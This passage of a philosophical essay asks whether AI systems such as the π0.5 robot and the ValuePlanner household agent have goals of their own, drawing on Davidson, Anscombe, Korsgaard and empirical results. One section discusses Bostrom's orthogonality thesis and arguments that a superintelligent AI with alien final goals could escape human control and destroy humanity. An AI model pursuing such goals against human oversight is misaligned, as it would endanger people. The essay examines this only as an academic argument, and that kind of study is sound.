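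By that standard, the goals of a robot running π0.5 are hardly its own. Whoever types the next prompt replaces the current goal, and the robot does nothing to keep or revise it. So Popa may be right about today's robots, but not because of where their goals came from. Chai and Railton likewise hold that taking goals from outside "is not inherent in the general idea of agency". They mention AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself and got better as its developers removed human input. But AlphaZero didn't choose to aim at winning, so it illustrates independence in choosing means more than in choosing ends.

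Dennett gives a bolder reply to the objection about derived agency. He imagines someone who wants to sleep until the 25th century and builds a robot to protect her body. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger and perhaps bargain with other robots for 400 years, but all its purposes derive from hers. Dennett says that we are in the same position, because natural selection designed us to preserve our genes, so if derived purposes aren't real, ours aren't either.

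Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines*, doubts that natural selection can play the part of a designer here. One objection is Elliott Sober's argument that selection only eliminates organisms and doesn't create their traits. Suppose an animal inherited sharp teeth from its mother, who had them because of a mutation. Its blunt-toothed uncle may have starved, but his death doesn't explain why the animal's teeth are sharp. Other philosophers, including Karen Neander, reply that selection can help explain traits when changes build up over many generations. Dennett's argument depends on this reply being right, but the example of the child and her parents doesn't, because it concerns how people acquire goals within a lifetime.

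In *Extended human agency*, Noller (2024) treats AI as an extension of human agency, both instrumentally and morally. This view fits a robot that does one job at a time for the person beside it, but it would fit less well if the robot kept pursuing a goal after everyone who had set that goal was gone.

### Goals we could recognise

Suppose a robot carries a bowl to the oven. We could say that it wants the bowl warm, or that it wants the bowl in the sink and believes the oven is the sink. If we can ascribe any belief we like, we can make any movement fit any goal. The encyclopedia entry *Davidson, Donald (1917–2003)* makes a similar point about people. We explain much of their odd behaviour by their beliefs and desires, but this explains nothing unless something limits which beliefs and desires we may ascribe.

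According to Davidson's principle of charity, we make sense of other people by looking for an interpretation on which they are consistent, believe truths and love the good, "all by our own lights". If interpretation has to work this way, an agent with completely alien values might be impossible to interpret.

Only the last part of the principle concerns values. Lander University's philosophy site divides charity into a principle of coherence, which looks for consistency in a speaker's thought, and a principle of correspondence, which assumes that the speaker is responding to the same features of the world as we would in similar circumstances. A robot that turned bowls upside down all day could satisfy both, because its behaviour would be consistent and it would be responding to the same bowls that we see.

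We can also recognise a goal without sharing it. When a dung beetle is rolling a ball of dung away from the heap and something knocks it off course, it sets off again, so we can see that it is trying to get the ball somewhere. If a robot kept a prime number of bowls on every shelf, its goal would be harder to identify, but an observer who kept taking bowls away would probably notice the pattern in how many it put back. If the robot's goal depended on something we can't perceive, such as how bowls reflect infrared light, we might well think its behaviour was random.

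Whether such a robot would be an agent is a further question. Davidson thought, roughly, that to have beliefs and desires is to be interpretable in this way. On that view, a robot that nobody could interpret, even with perfect evidence, would have none. List treats a good interpretation as evidence of agency, so he can allow for agents that we fail to recognise. If he is right, charity limits what observers can discover, and an agent could still have values unlike ours.

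Other philosophers doubt that interpretation has to be charitable in Davidson's sense. Lander University also describes Richard Grandy's principle of humanity, under which we assume that a person's beliefs are related to reality in roughly the way ours are. This makes it easier to ascribe understandable mistakes. If a robot reaches for the reflection of a bowl in the oven door, we can say it was fooled, as a person might be. But a robot may also make errors that a person wouldn't, such as closing its hand on the empty spot where bowls used to stand when there is a bowl in plain view on the left. Assuming that robots make human-like mistakes could therefore mislead us as much as assuming that they have human-like wisdom.

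McGinn, in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, argues that ascribing beliefs to someone doesn't require charity, the assumption that most of their beliefs are true. If it did, he says, most of our beliefs would have to be true, and sceptical worries, such as whether there is an external world, would never arise. He thinks it is absurd to dispose of scepticism so easily. He prefers to start with what the subject perceives and ascribe beliefs afterwards.

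Researchers can identify a robot's goals more easily than a person's, because they have the robot's camera images and can intervene in its network. When they copied the activity at the word "banana" from one run of π0.5 into another, the arm went to the banana in its new place. They didn't have to assume that fetching bananas was a sensible thing to want. Charitable assumptions of that kind matter most when an interpreter has only behaviour to go on.

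### Wanting a saucer of mud

In *Intention*, Anscombe imagines a man who says he wants a saucer of mud, but not for anything; he just wants it. She thinks we would try to find out what is desirable about it. Perhaps the mud symbolizes something, delights him, or gives him something to call his own. If he rejects every such suggestion, we can no longer make sense of the idea that he wants the mud.

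This is a version of a doctrine called the guise of the good, which holds that to want something is to see it as good in some way. The good needn't be moral. Anscombe discusses Satan's line in *Paradise Lost*, "Evil, be thou my good", and argues that even this can make sense if the good he sees in evil is that his will remains free and unsubmissive. The thing wanted needn't actually be good either. She compares wanting to judging, because we judge things to be true even though many of our judgements are false.

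Davidson included something similar when he compared desires and beliefs to the premises of an argument. *Machine Intentions* explains that the premise giving the goal can be an evaluation, such as "clearing up is good". If carrying this bowl to the sink is clearing up, it follows that carrying it there is good. Hurley (2020), in *Davidson's Debt to Anscombe*, argues against the philosopher Robert Myers that Davidson follows Anscombe in taking desires to consist partly of evaluative judgements.

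If Anscombe is right, π0.5 would need something in it that represents the result of its task as worth having, as well as a prompt telling it what to do, to have a motivation. A robot with a language-model planner might answer the question "What for?" by saying that a clear counter leaves room to cook, because people give reasons like that in its training text. To test whether this answer reflects what influences its behaviour, we could tell the robot that nobody will be cooking and see whether it still clears the counter.

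The guise of the good has well-known counterexamples. David Velleman points out that small children want things before they have the concept of something being worth wanting. Rosalind Hursthouse describes people who act from strong emotion, such as someone who tears at a photograph of a person she hates. She needn't think any good will come of it. Quinn intended Radioman to support the doctrine, but Radioman's urge may seem strange only because it is so isolated.

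A defender can say that seeing something as good is more like an appearance than a judgement. A biscuit can look good to a child who lacks the concept of goodness, and tearing the photograph can seem satisfying for a moment. This handles the counterexamples better but makes the condition easier for a machine to meet. If an appearance of goodness is just a state that marks an outcome as one to bring about, it is hard to distinguish from List and Pettit's motivational state. Requiring a judgement instead would imply that many children and animals don't want anything.

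Goal-directed control may be a reasonable middle position. A robot that stopped taking bowls to the sink once it learned about the drain cleaner would be comparing outcomes by how well they served its purposes. This is a kind of evaluation that requires more than a fixed target. But the values it assigned could be nothing like ours. The robot might rate broken bowls above whole ones and still adjust its behaviour sensibly when bowls became harder to break.

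### Agents without morals

Agency in the ordinary sense doesn't require moral concern. A burglar who plans a break-in with no thought for the people who live there is an agent, and so is a cat that pushes a glass off a table. The philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker once argued that computers can't act because they lack a first-person perspective. *Machine Intentions* describes her later work, in which she distinguished minimal agency from rational and moral agency. Infants and adult animals have the minimal kind, which doesn't involve reflecting on what they do. She also denied that being made for a purpose makes an artefact inferior to a natural object. Popa likewise accepts minimal agency in AI systems but denies that they can be morally responsible.

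The main philosophical argument against separating agency from human values comes from constitutivism, the view that some norms follow from what it is to act at all. Christine Korsgaard, its best-known defender, argues that these include moral norms. If she is right, a robot with no moral commitments would be defective as an agent, much as a house that lets in the rain is defective as a house.

This argument needs agency to have a definite nature from which the norms follow. Walden (2018), in *Nature, agency, and the nature of agency*, considers the philosopher Elijah Millgram's arguments that it has none, and concludes that agency does have a nature, but an essentially contested one, like the nature of art. Walden thinks this undermines traditional constitutivism but leaves room for a different version. Even the traditional version is mainly about beings who can reflect on their reasons,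 so it wouldn't show that a cat or a simple robot isn't an agent.

Dai contrasts her mechanistic account with a "volitional" one, based on the philosopher Charles Taylor's work, on which an agent makes decisions according to its own desires. She argues that AI systems aren't ethical agents on the volitional view, and she doesn't think they are moral agents on the mechanistic view either. A system might represent a moral judgement and still lack the control to act on it. For example, a robot might classify a lit stove as dangerous but be unable to turn it off.

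On ethical questions, she prefers to treat an AI system as the outcome of a political process in which people with conflicting aims decide how it should behave. For example, whether a household robot should report a bruise it sees on a child's arm depends on how people weigh privacy against protecting the child, and more data about households won't settle that.

The law may also be able to treat a machine's conduct as intentional without treating the machine as a moral agent. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) propose a way to decide when AI-generated conduct should count as intentional for particular legal purposes, and apply it to wrongful-death claims against a chatbot provider. They argue that this serves the practical purposes of AI personhood without attributing consciousness or moral standing to AI systems, and keeps humans responsible. If that works, a court wouldn't have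 to decide whether the toy robot's goals belonged to its designers before holding the company liable for the child's injury.

### Intelligence and final goals

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that a robot would not necessarily acquire better values as it became more intelligent. According to his orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. For example, a very intelligent machine could have the final goal of making as many paperclips as possible.

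Bostrom says "more or less" because the thesis has some limits; for example, a very simple system couldn't have a goal too complicated for it to represent. By "intelligence" he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, which an agent can have whatever its ends are. The thesis is about what is possible, so we can't infer from it which goals engineers are likely to produce. It is also compatible with an artificial agent's goals coming from people, since people could build the paperclip machine. If the thesis is true, even a highly intelligent agent could have a goal that is neither human-like nor moral.

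The training of π0.5 shows a modest version of this independence, because the network would have learned to throw clean bowls in the bin just as readily if the demonstrators had done so. Its vision-language part also learned from text and images on the web, so it may have started with some associations between bowls and where people keep them, but these would also have been different if the data had been.

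Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object to arguments that use the orthogonality thesis to show that AI could destroy humanity. These arguments also need the premise that AI may become so intelligent that humans lose control of it. Müller and Cannon argue that this premise relies on general intelligence of the kind people have, while the orthogonality thesis relies on purely instrumental intelligence. People can ask whether a goal is worth pursuing. If a superintelligent machine could do everything people can do, it could ask this too, and we couldn't assume that it would keep its original goal. If it couldn't ask, it would lack one of the abilities that make human intelligence general.

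The distinction between the two kinds of intelligence is useful because a robot told to clear the counter might plan brilliantly and still be unable to consider whether the job matters when there is a fire in the room. But an agent that can question a goal won't necessarily give it up. The paperclip machine could understand every argument in ethics without being motivated by any of them, just as some people understand moral arguments and don't care. Whether that is possible depends on a long-standing dispute over whether someone can sincerely judge an action wrong without being at all motivated to avoid it. Müller and Cannon's objection therefore shows that a generally intelligent agent might revise its goals, but not that it would revise them towards ours.

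Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, considers a system an agent to the extent that it adapts its behaviour robustly, across many environments, to achieve coherent goals. (This is a different Ward from the one who wrote about directive representation.) A person must also understand other minds, be self-aware, and be able to reflect on its goals and change them. On this view, a machine unable to reflect on its goals could be an agent but not a person.

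### A household agent with human values

Even if a robot doesn't need human values to be an agent, engineers can try to give it some. *Bridging Values and Behavior* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes ValuePlanner, an agent that decides what to do around the house without instructions. It exists only in a simulated home with 94 objects, and it receives a complete list of them, so it doesn't have to find anything by looking.

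Its values come from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who describes ten basic kinds of human value. Zhang and colleagues reduced these to seven that suited one agent living alone:

- physical security, such as food and rest
- a safe and orderly environment
- pleasure
- stimulation
- achievement
- stewardship, such as watering plants and tidying
- enrichment, meaning the quality of everyday routines

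They left out power, tradition and universalism (Schwartz's term for concern for all people and nature). They made benevolence, which Schwartz defines as care for the people close to you, part of stewardship because nobody else was in the house. So even this deliberately human set of values contains almost no moral concern for others.

Each version of the agent has a persona, a fixed list of weights that state how much each value matters to it. The value of a day's activities is

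$$\Delta V=\sum_{i=1}^{7} w_i\,\Delta V_i,$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of value $i$ and $\Delta V_i$ is how much the day's activities added to that value. Suppose, with invented numbers, that cleaning the kitchen adds 6 to stewardship and playing a game adds 7 to pleasure. An agent with weights of 0.9 for stewardship and 0.1 for pleasure gets 5.4 from cleaning and 0.7 from the game, so it should clean. If the weights are the other way round, it gets 0.6 and 6.3, and should play.

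A language model proposes a list of sub-goals, such as a full cup or a clean table. Given a second prompt, the model criticises the list by assessing whether another plan would fit the weights better. These two steps alternate for up to four rounds. A conventional planning program then works out the actions for each sub-goal, or reports that it can't find a plan. After each sub-goal, the language model reviews the rest of the list.

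Zhang and colleagues compared ValuePlanner with four other designs based on language models. They used five personas, each starting once rested and once exhausted or hungry. Another language model scored the results and inferred each agent's priorities from its actions. The researchers then measured how closely the order of these priorities matched the assigned order, with 1 meaning the two were identical.

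| Design | Value gained | Match with assigned priorities | Different kinds of action |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, which plans one step at a time | 7.60 | 0.81 | 7.27 |
| Reflexion | 11.48 | 0.76 | 10.5 |
| Plan-and-Solve | 11.80 | 0.79 | 10.6 |
| D2A, which simulates desires | 11.91 | 0.75 | 10.10 |
| ValuePlanner | 17.08 | 0.80 | 16.07 |

ValuePlanner gained more value, but its behaviour didn't match its persona any better than ReAct's did. All five designs received the same descriptions of the values, so the advantage seems to come from planning. Without the rounds of criticism, ValuePlanner gained 12.42, barely more than D2A. A version that never reviewed its list after a sub-goal gained 18.30, slightly more than the full system, but more of its actions failed (5.13% compared with 2.97%).

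People could recognise the personas to some extent. In one study, participants watched 16 of ValuePlanner's runs and guessed the order of its priorities, doing clearly better than chance. In another, 13 people compared pairs of runs, and their preferences correlated strongly with the language model's scores. The agent also responded to its condition, sleeping first if it started exhausted, even with a high weight for achievement. From the same starting state, a persona that favoured pleasure chose leisure, while one that favoured stewardship cleaned.

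These results are fairly good evidence that the weights act as a motivation, in the sense that they set what the system brings about. Changing them changes which sub-goals the system chooses, and it finds different actions for the same sub-goal in different circumstances. ValuePlanner also decides between competing aims, which π0.5 leaves to the person writing the prompt. On List and Pettit's account, there is a good case that ValuePlanner is an agent within its simulated home.

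The total value in the formula is a poorer candidate for the agent's motivation, because Zhang and colleagues calculate it after a run has finished. During the run, the weights listed in the prompt affect the agent's choices, together with whatever the language model has learned about how a person with those priorities behaves.

The names of the values are also more human than the states they label. An agent with a high weight for "hedonism" sits on the sofa and plays games, as somebody who valued pleasure would, but nothing in its design gives it pleasure. "Stewardship" is easier to take literally, because an agent can water a plant without feeling anything. Researchers could test how much the agent relies on the label by pairing "stewardship" with the description of hedonism. If the agent still cleaned, its motivation would depend partly on associations with the word, not only on its designers'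 definition.

Whether the values are the agent's own is a separate question. Designers chose the weights, but that alone doesn't settle it, since parents also choose many of the values they pass on. ValuePlanner, however, has no way to make those values its own afterwards, because it can't revise the weights in light of what it experiences and nothing in the design would protect them from change. If someone swapped the weights partway through the day, an agent that had been cleaning would probably start resting instead.
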